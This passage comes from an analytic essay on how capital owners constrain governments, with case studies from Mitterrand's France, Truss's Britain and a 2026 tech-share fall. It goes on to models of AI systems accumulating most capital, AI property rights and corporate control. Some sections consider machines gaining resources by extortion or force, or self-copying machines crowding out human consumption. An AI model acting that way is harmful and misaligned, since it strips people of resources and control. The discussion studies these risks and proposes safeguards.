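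A government can weaken that control by borrowing to build hospitals or subsidise food, which creates jobs whether or not owners feel confident. Kalecki thought business leaders in the United States and France opposed such spending in the 1930s, even though it would have raised their profits, because it threatened their hold over governments and workers. Workers would fear dismissal less if other jobs were easy to find. But such spending works only if the country has spare labour, materials and plant. If one owner held 90 per cent of the capital, that owner could refuse to build a hospital the government ordered, and the government would need force as well as money to get it built.

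Kalecki attributed a "class instinct" to business leaders. The American sociologist Fred Block doesn't rely on one in his 1977 essay, which Jacobin republished as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*. He argues that owners understand their own interests but generally don't know how to keep capitalism as a whole going. Officials have to think about that, because in a slump they lose tax revenue and then public support. Block calls owners' lobbying and donations the "icing on the cake", because officials would avoid frightening investors even if nobody lobbied them.

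Block describes what tends to happen when a left-wing government tries major reforms, drawing partly on Chile under Salvador Allende. Currency traders expect inflation and start selling as soon as the election result is known. If the government presses on instead of reassuring them, prices rise, the trade balance worsens and money leaves the country, until the government has to control prices, imports and foreign exchange. These controls give owners new reasons not to invest. Unemployment and shortages then destroy the government's popularity, and it loses office through an election, a parliamentary defeat or a coup. Some owners usually do conspire against the government, but Block thinks each owner's ordinary caution is enough to bring it down.

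He thinks this veto fails during major wars, deep depressions and postwar reconstruction. A government at war controls the movement of capital, and its military orders keep factories busy. In a depression, owners have already stopped investing and have little left to withhold. States expanded most in these periods. Once recovery begins, owners regain their veto and officials give up some of their new powers.

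In "The Market as Prison" (1982), the political scientist Charles Lindblom emphasised that the penalty for reform is automatic. Farrelly (2007) explains in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* that many reforms bring unemployment or a sluggish economy on their own, so the market holds back change without stopping it completely. If the minimum wage doubled overnight, for example, a café owner might let two waiters go just to stay open, but voters would still blame the minister.

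This example also exposes a weakness in the argument. If a café owned by its waiters would have to cut jobs too, the obstacle is the policy's cost rather than any special power of private owners. Evidence of structural power has to show harm that occurs because private owners decide where investment goes.

### A tax that need not reduce investment

Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein tested the logic of this view with a mathematical model in "Structural Dependence of the State on Capital" (1988). They concluded that the right tax, once in force, can take a great deal from owners without reducing investment, but that investment may fall while owners expect the tax and it has not yet taken effect.

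Suppose an owner makes a profit of 100, invests 40 and spends 60. The government introduces a 25 per cent tax on profit she doesn't invest. If she still invests 40, she pays 15 in tax and has 45 to spend.

She could avoid some of the tax by investing more, or make up for her lost spending by investing less, so we need to check what she gains by waiting. If she takes 10 out of the business now, she pays 2.5 in tax and can spend 7.5. If she leaves the 10 in for a year at a 10 per cent return, it grows to 11, and after tax she can spend 8.25. That is 10 per cent more than 7.5, exactly the reward she would get for waiting if there were no tax. In general, with a tax rate *t* and a return *r*, the reward is

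(1 − *t*)(1 + *r*) / (1 − *t*) = 1 + *r*,

and the tax rate cancels out. She has no new reason to invest less, unless being poorer changes how much she wants to save. By contrast, an ordinary 25 per cent tax on all profit would take a quarter of the return itself and cut her reward from 10 to 7.5 per cent.

Suppose the tax starts next year and she knows it. She can take out and spend 10 today, or leave it in and have 8.25 next year. She would need a 33 per cent return to break even, so she takes the money out. Investment falls before parliament has voted, even though the tax would have done no harm once in force. If the slump frightens ministers into dropping the bill, owners will have blocked it without any of them intending to.

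The government could reduce the damage by acting quickly or by surprise. But owners who have been surprised once may expect it to happen again, and if they expect another rise next year, the same calculation applies every year. The model also assumes that an owner spends her profits where the government can tax them. If she can spend them abroad, the tax no longer cancels out.

### Capital flight and Mitterrand's France

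A factory can't leave the country, but its owner can sell it, exchange the money for foreign currency and invest it abroad. She can also keep the factory running and build the next one abroad, or move away herself, as several billionaires did when they left California ahead of a proposed wealth tax. If many owners sell the country's currency at once and the government lets it float, the currency loses value and imports become more expensive. If the government has promised a fixed exchange rate, the central bank must use its foreign reserves to buy what they sell. When its reserves run low, the government has to raise interest rates, restrict foreign exchange or devalue.

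A trade deficit drains the same reserves, because importers also sell the national currency to pay foreign suppliers. This makes it hard to tell how much of the pressure on a government comes from owners. The best-known case of capital flight in a rich democracy also involved a trade deficit.

After François Mitterrand won the French presidency in May 1981, his government raised the minimum wage, pensions and family benefits, hired more public workers, taxed large fortunes, and nationalised most large banks and several industrial groups. Investors had begun selling francs before he took office, and the government tightened exchange controls within days. France belonged to the European Monetary System, whose members kept their exchange rates within narrow bands, and it had to devalue in October 1981, June 1982 and March 1983. Together, the three realignments raised the price of a German mark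 in francs by about 30 per cent. The government froze wages and prices after the second. After the third, it raised taxes, cut spending, made better-off taxpayers lend it money, and limited how much currency tourists could take abroad.

The early part of this story closely resembles Block's scenario, but much of it would have happened even if workers had owned every firm in France. The government increased household spending while France's main trading partners were in recession, so imports grew quickly and exports didn't. French inflation was about twice Germany's, which made French goods steadily less competitive at a fixed exchange rate. These problems would probably have forced a devaluation eventually, but capital flight brought it forward and left ministers less time to see whether their programme would work.

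Mitterrand also had an alternative, though investors had made it harder to choose. In March 1983 some of his ministers and advisers urged him to leave the European Monetary System, let the franc float and restrict imports. He hesitated for days. Treasury officials warned that a floating franc would fall steeply, and leaving would have damaged a European project he cared about. He chose to stay, which required austerity.

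Capital flight did not get owners their property back either. The state kept the nationalised banks and companies, and the wealth tax, until the right won the 1986 parliamentary election and began to reverse both policies. So French owners failed to choose the government in 1981 or block the nationalisations, but they helped to make Mitterrand's spending programme too costly to continue.

### Tax cuts and the British bond market

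In 2022, investors turned against a British government that was trying to cut taxes on high incomes and profits. On 23 September Kwasi Kwarteng, finance minister under the new prime minister Liz Truss, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year, which he planned to pay for by borrowing. They included abolishing the top rate of income tax and cancelling a planned rise in corporation tax. He published no independent forecast of the effect on the public finances. Within days the pound fell to a record low against the dollar, and the yield on 30-year government bonds rose from below 4 per cent to about 5 per cent.

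Pension funds made the fall in bond prices worse. Many had used borrowed money to increase their exposure to government bonds. As prices fell, their lenders demanded more collateral, so the funds sold bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down again. On 28 September the Bank of England stopped the spiral by promising to buy bonds. Kwarteng dropped the cut to the top rate and then lost his job. His successor reversed most of the other measures, and Truss announced her resignation on 20 October.

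The bond sales are hard to describe as owners defending their common interests. A rich bondholder could have welcomed the tax cut and still sold her bonds because she expected inflation or heavy borrowing to reduce their value. The pension funds sold because they had to, and much of the money they managed belonged to ordinary workers. The episode supports Block's account, in which scattered decisions are enough to constrain a government, more than Kalecki's idea of a class instinct. A defender of Kalecki could answer that investors objected to the borrowing and might have accepted the same tax cuts if the government had paid for them by cutting benefits.

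Some of the pressure on Truss in the 2022 crisis came from the Bank of England, an independent branch of the state. Kalecki had pointed out that a central bank can hold interest rates steady however much a government borrows, as the Bank was doing during the Second World War. In 2022 the Bank showed that it could still calm the market within a day, but it set an end date for its bond purchases and would not finance Truss's programme.

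### The fall in American technology shares in November 2026

American technology shares fell sharply on 5 November 2026, two days after Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. The technology-heavy Nasdaq fell by 5.52 per cent and the broader S&P 500 by 4.36 per cent, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Nasdaq posts biggest daily drop in 19 months*. The companies in the S&P 500 lost $3 trillion in value.

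The most widely reported cause was fear that newly elected Democrats would slow the construction of AI data centres. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had promised to halt new ones. Voters in ten states had also supported some form of restriction in all but one of 41 ballot measures on data centres, as Mollman (2026) reported in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*. The losses fit this explanation, since chipmakers that supply data centres were among the worst hit, with Nvidia falling by 9.3 per cent and Advanced Micro Devices by 17.3 per cent.

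But the sell-off had other causes. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* explains that AI shares had already been swinging for months because borrowing had become expensive and critics thought the shares were overpriced. That day, the chipmaker Qualcomm had just reported disappointing sales, and two Federal Reserve officials hinted at higher interest rates. Some investors were also selling to lock in gains from the day before, according to NDTV's *'Worst Drop In 19 Months'*.

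The fall is hard to blame on the election alone, because the S&P 500 had risen by 1.6 per cent the day before, on 4 November, when investors already knew that Democrats had won, as Gioino (2026) noted in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*. Investors may have needed a day to work out what the results meant for data centres, whose developers' shares were already falling. Nobody has shown how much of the $3 trillion loss each cause accounts for.

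As in Przeworski and Wallerstein's model, investors were reacting to laws that did not yet exist, and the new Congress would not sit until January. But the winners did not back down after the fall. Hinojosa said the same day that Texas needed "to stop what we are doing with data centers" until it had laws to protect residents (The Korea Times, *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens*, 2026). Her Republican predecessor had already stopped connecting new data centres to the grid. The S&P 500 had recovered most of its loss by 11 November (Los Angeles Times, *AI stocks rebound, and Wall Street nearly returns to where it was*, 2026).

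The fall in share prices also put less pressure on the government than the British crisis had. The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell that day from 4.90 to 4.84 per cent, making federal borrowing slightly cheaper. Lower share prices did not by themselves mean that companies were investing less, and people who voted against data centres might be pleased if companies built fewer of them. The government would face more pressure if construction slowed and unemployment rose, because AP credits AI spending with much of the country's economic growth. Campaign spending had not determined who governed, either. Elon Musk spent nearly half a billion dollars on Republican candidates, and his party lost Congress.

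### When the constraint is weak

Critics of structural theories point out that governments often defy business. The United States created agencies to regulate pollution and workplace safety in 1970, at considerable cost to industry. In *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989), the political scientist David Vogel argued that American business loses political influence when the public takes prosperity for granted and regains it when people worry about the economy. This seems to contradict Block, who thought owners lost their veto in depressions. Both could be right if owners have the most influence between boom and depression, when voters fear a slump but there is still plenty of investment to lose.

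Skocpol (1980) tested theories like Block's against the New Deal, the American reforms of the 1930s, and found that they gave too little weight to political parties and the state's own organisation. A depression may free a government from investors' pressure, but the government still needs a party that will pass its laws and officials who can carry them out.

The constraint also seems to be stronger on some policies than on others. Layna Mosley interviewed and surveyed investors for *Global Capital and National Governments* (2003). She found that those lending to rich countries paid close attention to inflation and budget deficits but much less to how governments divided their spending, while those lending to poorer countries looked at a wider range of policies. Her findings fit both Mitterrand's trouble with inflation and Truss's with borrowing. They also help explain how countries with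 high taxes and large welfare states can borrow cheaply.

As capital became more mobile, rich countries cut their average tax rate on company profits from above 40 per cent in the early 1980s to below 25 per cent. Yet revenue from the tax did not fall as a share of national income, partly because governments removed deductions and partly because profits grew. It is therefore clearer that competition for investment changed how governments taxed companies than that it reduced how much they collected.

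Public attention also matters. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper compared political fights over hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted when voters ignored the subject, because politicians relied on the managers' expertise and heard little from anyone else. Once voters paid attention, politicians had more to gain by opposing the managers. The votes on data centres fit this pattern well. But Culpepper's evidence is mainly about lobbying and expertise, and publicity is less useful against a fall in investment or a run on a currency. Truss's budget dominated the British news for weeks, but her government still had to abandon it.

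## Whether AI systems could come to hold most of the capital

The investors who turned against Truss already held billions of pounds' worth of British bonds, whereas AI systems legally own nothing. To reach the 90 per cent in the earlier example, their capital would have to grow from almost nothing, and faster than every other owner's, for decades. Economists know a fair amount about when one group's capital can outgrow everyone else's, though most of their work on this was about rich families.

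### Why accumulation used to correct itself

In their December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel argue that when owners buy more tools and the number of workers stays the same, each extra tool earns less. A carpenter has two hands, for example, so a third hammer is worth much less to her than the first two. Workers can also ask for more pay, because there are fewer of them for each tool. As the rich accumulated capital, they therefore pushed down their own returns and raised other people's wages.

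How far this goes depends on how easily firms can swap workers for machines. Economists measure it with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of machines, firms increase the ratio of machines to workers by σ per cent. In the standard model,

capital income / wages = *c* × (*K*/*L*)^((σ − 1)/σ),

where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *c* is a constant. When σ is below 1 the exponent is negative, so more capital means a smaller share of income for its owners, and economists call capital and labour gross complements. When σ is above 1 more capital means a larger share, and the two are gross substitutes.

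Suppose a country's income is 100, of which owners receive 30 and workers 70, and the capital stock then doubles. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is 0.5, national income rises to 118 and wages rise to 97, but owners' income falls to 21, although they own twice as much capital. If σ is 2, owners' income rises to 48 and their share of national income rises from 30 to 38 per cent, while wages still rise by about 12 per cent.

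Bond and Kremens (2024) report in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* that most estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, fall between 0.4 and 0.7. Piketty's argument that inequality tends to spiral requires a value above 1, so Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. They think he will be right about the future, because AI and robots could supply the labor that now has to come from people.

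### An economy without the bottleneck

If machines can do every job, the production function, which relates what goes into production to what comes out, shrinks to

*Y* = *AK*.

Output *Y* is the capital stock *K* times a constant *A*, the amount that each unit of capital produces in a year. Production no longer needs labour, so the thousandth robot is as useful as the first, and owners can double their capital without lowering the return on it. That return is *A* minus depreciation, the value that capital loses each year through wear and obsolescence.

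Small differences in saving rates compound indefinitely. An owner's wealth grows at *s* × *r* a year if she earns a return *r* and saves a fraction *s* of it. Suppose two families have equal fortunes and earn a return of 10 per cent. If one saves half its income and the other 60 per cent, their fortunes grow by 5 and 6 per cent a year. The thriftier family has 72 per cent of their combined wealth after a century and 94 per cent after three. If the return were 40 per cent, it would have 96 per cent after one century. Trammell and Patel expect returns after full automation to be many times higher than 5 per cent, so the high-return case may be more relevant.

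Differences in returns would widen the gap further. Rich investors can buy into young private companies that ordinary savers can't, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. At present, company founders break up old concentrations of wealth by making new fortunes. If AI systems founded the companies instead, the new fortunes would go to their owners.

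Trammell and Patel picture human heirs eventually owning nearly everything. One reader of their essay replied that the owners would more likely be AI systems. The reader argued that rapid change creates new kinds of capital, and that AI systems would be better than people at valuing it. But Trammell and Patel expect everyone with the same budget to be able to buy equally good AI investment advice. If so, a skilled AI system makes its client rich. To increase their own share of capital, AI systems would have to keep some of the proceeds and reinvest a larger fraction of them than people do.

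### From 1 per cent to 99

Suppose AI systems hold 1 per cent of a country's capital, and their holdings grow by 20 per cent a year while everyone else's grow by 5 per cent. Both groups could be earning the same 20 per cent return, with AI systems reinvesting all of it and people spending three quarters of theirs.

The ratio of AI-held to other capital starts at 1 to 99 and grows each year by a factor of 1.20/1.05, or about 1.143. AI systems hold half of all capital when the ratio reaches 1, which takes

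ln 99 / ln 1.143 ≈ 34 years.

In this scenario, AI systems would hold 13 per cent of the capital after 20 years, which might not alarm anyone. They would reach half after 34 years, 89 per cent after 50 and 99 per cent after about 69. Starting with a smaller share would delay them only a little. From a tenth of 1 per cent, they would need about 52 years to reach half. The difference in growth rates matters far more. If people saved enough for their own capital to grow by 15 per cent a year, AI systems would take 108 years to reach half.

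A government could close the gap with a levy on AI-held capital at the end of each year. If we ignore where the revenue goes, a levy of 12.5 per cent freezes the AI share at 1 per cent, because 1.20 × 0.875 = 1.05. On a holding that has grown from 100 to 120, the levy takes 15, the same amount that people in the example spend. With a levy of 10 per cent, AI-held capital grows by 8 per cent a year and reaches half of the total after about 163 years. Even this lower levy delays that point by more than a century, provided that the government can find the assets and collect. If the government gave the revenue to people who invested it, the AI share would grow more slowly.

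Trammell and Patel suggest extending to individuals the kind of rule that requires American foundations to pay out 5 per cent of their assets each year. If AI systems had to spend 12.5 per cent of their assets each year on something other than investment, their share of capital would stay constant, as it would under the levy.

The example's weakest assumption is that the gap lasts for decades. Fast-growing fortunes usually slow down because the owner dies, the heirs spend the money, or the opportunity runs out.

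### Patience and risk

In 1928 Frank Ramsey conjectured that if some people are more patient than others, the most patient will end up with all the capital. In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, Becker (1980) proved a version of this for households that can't borrow against their future wages.

Suppose one household keeps saving as long as it earns at least 3 per cent after depreciation, and a second saves only if it earns at least 4 per cent. While capital is scarce and earns 6 per cent, both save. As capital accumulates, the return falls. Once it drops below 4 per cent, the second household starts to spend its savings while the first keeps buying capital. The return settles at 3 per cent, by which point the first household owns all the capital and the second lives on its wages.

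This happens even when capital and labour are complements. The old correction protected workers' incomes, but in this model it did not spread ownership. After full automation, a household that had run down its savings would have no wages to live on.

Real wealth has never become this concentrated, and one reason is that patience doesn't pass reliably from parents to children. In a model by Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), some people die each period and leave their wealth to heirs whose patience is random, which is enough to stop the most patient from owning everything. Bouché and Pakhnin found in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* that less patient people may also keep some capital if newcomers with no wealth keep entering the economy. An AI system doesn't have to die, and its copies could be exactly as patient as the original. But its patience would come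 from its training and instructions, so its developers and users could make it spend.

Attitudes to risk sort investors in a similar way. An investor who follows the Kelly rule stakes whatever amount maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth, which gives the fastest long-run growth. Suppose she can bet repeatedly at even odds on something that comes up 60 per cent of the time. Under the rule, she stakes 20 per cent of her wealth each time, and it typically grows by about 2 per cent a bet. If she stakes 10 per cent, it grows by 1.5 per cent. If she stakes half, her average result across all possible runs of luck is much better, but only because of a few enormous wins. In a typical run she loses more than 3 per cent a bet.

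Trammell and Patel find that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, and some people invest roughly as the Kelly rule prescribes, the probability that those people own at least any given fraction of the world's wealth below 100% tends to 1 over time. An AI system could keep following the rule after a bad year. But so could a person who let an AI system invest for her, so the rule favours disciplined investors in general more than AI systems.

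### Whether returns would stay high enough

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that capital could keep growing in the way Trammell and Patel describe. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he points out that a rising capital share can stop well short of 100 per cent. To reach 100 per cent, either labour must become worthless, which requires machines to replace people perfectly in every task, or capital must grow without limit. Capital will grow without limit only if its return exceeds depreciation plus the reward savers want for waiting, however much capital already exists.

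That hurdle could be high. Albrecht thinks advanced AI hardware might lose 30 per cent of its value each year, mostly because better models make it obsolete. If savers also want 3 per cent for waiting, every new machine has to earn 33 per cent a year for accumulation to continue indefinitely. If a shortage of land or some other input pushes the return below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with the capital share at 70 or 80 per cent. Rapid progress helps accumulation by making machines good substitutes for workers, but it also hinders it by making them obsolete sooner.

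Albrecht's objection is a good reason to doubt that wages would vanish, and it also undermines the assumption that AI-held capital could grow by 20 per cent a year for 69 years. To grow that fast with depreciation of 30 per cent, the capital would have to produce half its own value every year. But the objection is much weaker against the claim that ownership could become concentrated, because Becker's patient household ends up with all the capital when accumulation has stopped. If AI systems owned 90 per cent of the capital and the capital share settled at 70 per cent, they would receive 63 per cent of national income.

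Albrecht also warns against the obvious remedy, a tax on capital. Savers who want a fixed return after tax will respond by building less capital, and workers with fewer machines earn less. This matters as long as workers are still needed, which he thinks could be a very long time.

Bond and Kremens reach a similar conclusion about wages from a model in which firms automate a fraction θ of the remaining tasks each year, so that full automation approaches but never quite arrives. The capital share goes to 100 per cent only if

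θ > (1 − σ)(*A* − δ − ρ),

where σ now measures how easily one task can stand in for another, δ is depreciation and ρ is savers' impatience. The right-hand side grows when capital is more productive. This seems backwards at first, but if machines pile up faster than firms find new tasks for them, the tasks that still need people become bottlenecks and wages rise.

Using American data for 1970 to 2019, Bond and Kremens estimate that firms automated about 0.9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. With σ at 0.5, firms would have had to automate more than two and a half times as fast for capital to take over. That gap is not enormous, and the data end before the current wave of AI, so we can't rule out that automation will pass the threshold.

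Their model also includes differences in how well people manage capital. Workers' investments lose value faster than owners' investments, and Bond and Kremens cite estimates that the difference in risk-adjusted returns is 1 to 3 percentage points a year. This has the same mathematical effect as a difference in patience. Owners always hold capital and workers always work, and if automation is slow enough, workers hold no capital.

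AI systems might well manage capital better than people do, and a lasting advantage in returns would tend to increase their share of it even if they were no more patient than people. But they could take a long time to acquire most of it. If AI-held capital grew by 5 per cent a year and people's by 3 per cent, an AI share of 1 per cent would take about 240 years to reach half. In that time, people could hand their savings to AI managers and earn the higher return themselves.

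### Machines as economic agents

All these models treat machines as things that people own. The economist Anton Korinek dropped that assumption. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, describes humans and machines in the same terms. Both use up resources to maintain themselves and multiply, whether the resources are food or electricity, and both supply work. Each population grows when its members receive more than they need to survive and shrinks when they receive less. In the simplest version,

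*Y* = *T*^α × (*A*ₕ*L*ₕ + *A*ₘ*L*ₘ)^(1 − α),

where *L*ₕ and *L*ₘ are the numbers of humans and machines, *A*ₕ and *A*ₘ are their productivity, and *T* is something nobody can make more of, such as land or energy.

The number of machines grows until one more would earn only its own upkeep, and this limits human wages. Suppose a machine costs $10,000 a year to run and does the work of ten people. In the long run it earns $10,000 a year, so a person who does a tenth as much earns $1,000. If she needs $5,000 to live on, she can't survive by working, and her wage falls further as machines improve.

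If humans live on a share of the rent from land and energy, their survival depends on who owns those resources. At one extreme, which Korinek calls the human maximum, humans collect all the rent and machines receive only their upkeep. He notes that we could describe this as humans owning everything, including the machines, or as the machines being "emancipated but broke". At the other extreme, machines collect all the rent and buy goods only for themselves. Korinek rejects the common reassurance that an economy needs human customers.

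In this model, an AI system could legally own itself and still have almost no wealth. AI systems would become rich by owning scarce resources. In Trammell and Patel's AI economy, by contrast, natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of income, as they do now, and may continue to do so for a long time. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if they describe successive stages. Machines would earn high returns while land and energy were still plentiful, and rent would matter more as machines filled the available space.

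Korinek shows that if machine productivity keeps rising, human labour's contribution and the human population both fall towards zero unless one of three conditions holds. The first is that humans keep all the rent, which means denying AI systems property rights. The second is that machines have no use for the resources people need. The third is that machines need something only human labour can produce. The last two seem hard to count on, since people and data centres both use land and energy.

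In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, a talk later in 2018, Korinek listed ways machines might gain control of resources. Within the property system, someone might give them some initial resources, and they might then accumulate more by being more productive or more patient than people. Outside it, they might use superior intelligence to extract money, or take resources by force, as computer viruses already take over other people's processors. He suggested guaranteeing everyone a subsistence income, or reserving some property for humans on restricted terms.

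Machines could also divert resources without owning anything. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either consumer goods or copies of themselves. If some machines copy themselves more than they should, and buyers can't tell them from the rest, these machines spread until the whole economy makes only machines and human consumption falls to zero. The result depends heavily on buyers never learning to spot the faulty machines, but it is a useful counterexample to the idea that barring AI systems from owning capital keeps resources under human control.

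### How AI systems could hold property

An AI system can't hold title itself, so the obvious route is a company that it runs. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that existing American law might allow a company with no human members. Someone would set up a limited liability company, write an operating agreement binding it to follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its only member. It is doubtful whether courts would tolerate such a company.

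Ownership could also lapse by accident. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an automated newsletter that collects subscriptions and pays its own bills. If every record of who owned it disappeared, it would carry on as before, but nobody would pay tax on its profits. Some people might disown their software to avoid the tax. Fagan proposes that the first person to gain access to such a system and take custody of it should become its owner, and should also receive a bounty if the system isn't worth having otherwise. Under that rule, people would have a reason to claim any AI system that had grown rich without an owner.

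Other legal scholars want to give AI systems more rights. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. They reason that humans and AI systems with different goals may each fear that the other will strike first. If both sides can gain from trade over many years, and courts enforce the deals, both have more to lose from a fight. But an AI system that can keep what it earns can also reinvest it, so the proposal would create the kind of owner described in the worked example. Supporters would have to show that reducing conflict is worth that risk, or combine the proposal with a tax.

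A later proposal, *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), recommends an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI systems would run and identifiable humans would have to own. The A-corp could hold property, sign contracts and appear in court. Its human owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, and courts would treat an action as the company's only if it carried that certificate. Delaware's corporate law, by contrast, requires human directors.

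Arbel and colleagues mainly want to work out whom to punish when one of many near-identical AI systems does harm. An A-corp would have money to lose, so its managers would have a reason to obey the law even if they didn't care about it. Arbel and colleagues also expect badly run A-corps to run out of money and the survivors to pursue coherent goals, which may differ from their owners'. That selection might make AI systems easier to govern, but it would also favour companies that hold on to their resources. How much of the wealth humans kept would then depend on whether owners could insist on being paid.

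The American states of Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have instead enacted laws that deny AI legal personhood, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. Tennessee's legislature passed its bill in April 2026 by 26 votes to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026*. Oklahoma's House had approved a similar bill by 94 to 2 in March, and at the end of June The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) also listed pending bills in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri.

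Some of the newer bills, in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin, would specifically bar AI systems from owning property or holding corporate office, according to AI Frontiers. Such laws would block Salib and Goldstein's proposal in the states that adopted them. But a person could still own a company and let an AI system make all its investments, and a human director could still approve whatever the system recommended.

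## Whether legal ownership carries control of what is owned

A human director who signed whatever an AI system recommended would have legal authority over a company but almost no influence on it. Small shareholders in large companies have been in a similar position for over a century. If legally owning an asset gives no say over its use, someone who owned 90 per cent of a country's capital might receive an enormous income but decide very little. Someone else might control most of that capital while owning little of it.

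### Scattered shareholders and their managers

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that the owners of America's largest companies no longer controlled them. They took most of their figures on control from Means's article *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931), which classified the 200 largest non-financial companies by who controlled them. These companies held nearly half of all non-financial corporate assets at the end of 1929. Means defined control as the ability, in practice, to choose most of a company's directors.

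By that test, managers controlled 44 per cent of the companies, which held 58 per cent of the group's assets. People who owned at least half the shares controlled only 11 per cent of the companies, with 6 per cent of the assets. In nearly all the others, someone with a smaller stake had control, either through a legal device such as non-voting shares or because no rival shareholder was big enough to compete.

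The largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad owned 0.34 per cent of it, and the top 20 together owned 2.7 per cent. At the annual election, a small shareholder could stay away, attend and cast votes that made no difference, or sign a proxy form giving her votes to a committee that the managers had picked. The committee then elected the directors, so the managers in effect chose their own successors. The closest parallel Means could find was the Catholic Church, where popes appoint the cardinals who elect the next pope.

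Small shareholders also had little reason to organise. Suppose better managers would add $100 million to a company's value, and a campaign to install them would cost $1 million. A shareholder with 0.1 per cent would gain $100,000, so she wouldn't pay for the campaign, even though the shareholders together would get back a hundred times its cost.

Shareholders did sometimes revolt. Those of the Childs restaurant chain threw out a management that, according to its critics, had tried to turn the customers into vegetarians. But removing management could be hard even for a powerful shareholder. John D. Rockefeller Jr. controlled 14.5 per cent of Standard Oil of Indiana and had dominated it for years, but when he asked its chairman to resign, the chairman refused. Rockefeller had to pay for a public campaign for the shareholders' votes, and in 1929 he won with 59 per cent of the total.

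### How later work revised the picture

Berle and Means's original classification of companies rested on weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, Cheffins and Bank (2009) report that only 21 of the 88 or so companies listed under management control clearly had no shareholder with 20 per cent of the votes. Berle and Means presumed that managers controlled some of the others, and included the rest because their main shareholder was itself a company controlled by its managers.

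A government committee with better data reported in 1940 that 139 of the 200 largest companies had a controlling owner or group. The economist Robert Gordon concluded from the same data that probably less than a third of the 176 companies he thought relevant had a small, compact group in control. Much of the disagreement was about when to count several owners as one, because many of the committee's "groups" were two or more families who happened to own shares in the same company.

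Cheffins and Bank conclude that ownership and control never separated completely in the United States, but that Berle and Means's account is still a sensible starting point. It describes other countries less well. *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1998) traced the ultimate owners of the 20 largest listed companies in each of 27 rich economies in the mid-1990s. Only 36 per cent of the companies had scattered ownership, meaning that no shareholder held at least a fifth of the votes. Families controlled 30 per cent and states 18 per cent. All 20 British companies and 16 of the 20 American ones had scattered ownership, but hardly any did in Argentina, Greece or Hong Kong.

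In at least 69 per cent of family-controlled companies, a member of the family held a top position. La Porta and colleagues found scattered ownership more often in countries whose laws protect small shareholders well. They explain that founders elsewhere are afraid to reduce their stakes, because whoever took control next could take the company's assets at the founders' expense.

A large block of shares usually brings control of a company. Berle and Means described how managers can gain control instead when ownership is spread across thousands of small holdings. A single owner of 90 per cent of the capital would largely avoid that problem, at least in choosing directors.

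### Controlling more than one owns

Pyramids and special voting shares let an owner control far more than she has paid for. Suppose a woman owns 51 per cent of a company called Alder. Alder's only asset is 51 per cent of Birch, and Birch's only asset is 51 per cent of Cedar, which owns a steelworks worth £1,000 million. Birch's stake in Cedar is worth £510 million, Alder's stake in Birch £260 million, and her stake in Alder £133 million. She picks Alder's board, which picks Birch's, which picks Cedar's. Her share of the profits is

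0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 0.13,

or 13 per cent, and she controls the whole steelworks. Three more layers would reduce her share to under 2 per cent.

The gap also gives her a reason to cheat the other investors. If she makes Cedar overpay by £10 million for coal from a mine she owns outright, she loses £1.3 million as a shareholder and gains £10 million as the seller.

Real owners have kept control with less than 13 per cent of the capital. Means described how the Van Sweringen brothers controlled eight American railways, with assets of over $2 billion, by investing less than $20 million. In the 1990s Peter Munk ran the Canadian mining company Barrick Gold. A holding company owned 16.3 per cent of Barrick, and Munk had 79.7 per cent of the holding company's votes but only 7.3 per cent of its capital, so his claim on Barrick's profits through that chain was about 1.2 per cent. La Porta and colleagues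 found that 26 per cent of the large companies with a controlling owner were controlled through pyramids.

A few families can control a great deal this way. Claessens, Djankov and Lang (2000), cited in the blog post *A Few Wealthy Families Control a Large Fraction of Many Economies*, found that the top 15 family pyramids in Hong Kong held corporate assets worth 84 per cent of GDP. Their share of the economy's capital was smaller, because a rich economy's capital is worth several years of its output, but the concentration is still remarkable.

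Dual-class shares have a similar effect without the extra companies. At Meta, which owns Facebook and develops AI models, Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg held nearly all the Class B shares, which gave him about 61 per cent of the votes with less than 14 per cent of the equity. Other shareholders have repeatedly backed proposals to give every share one vote, and he has outvoted them.

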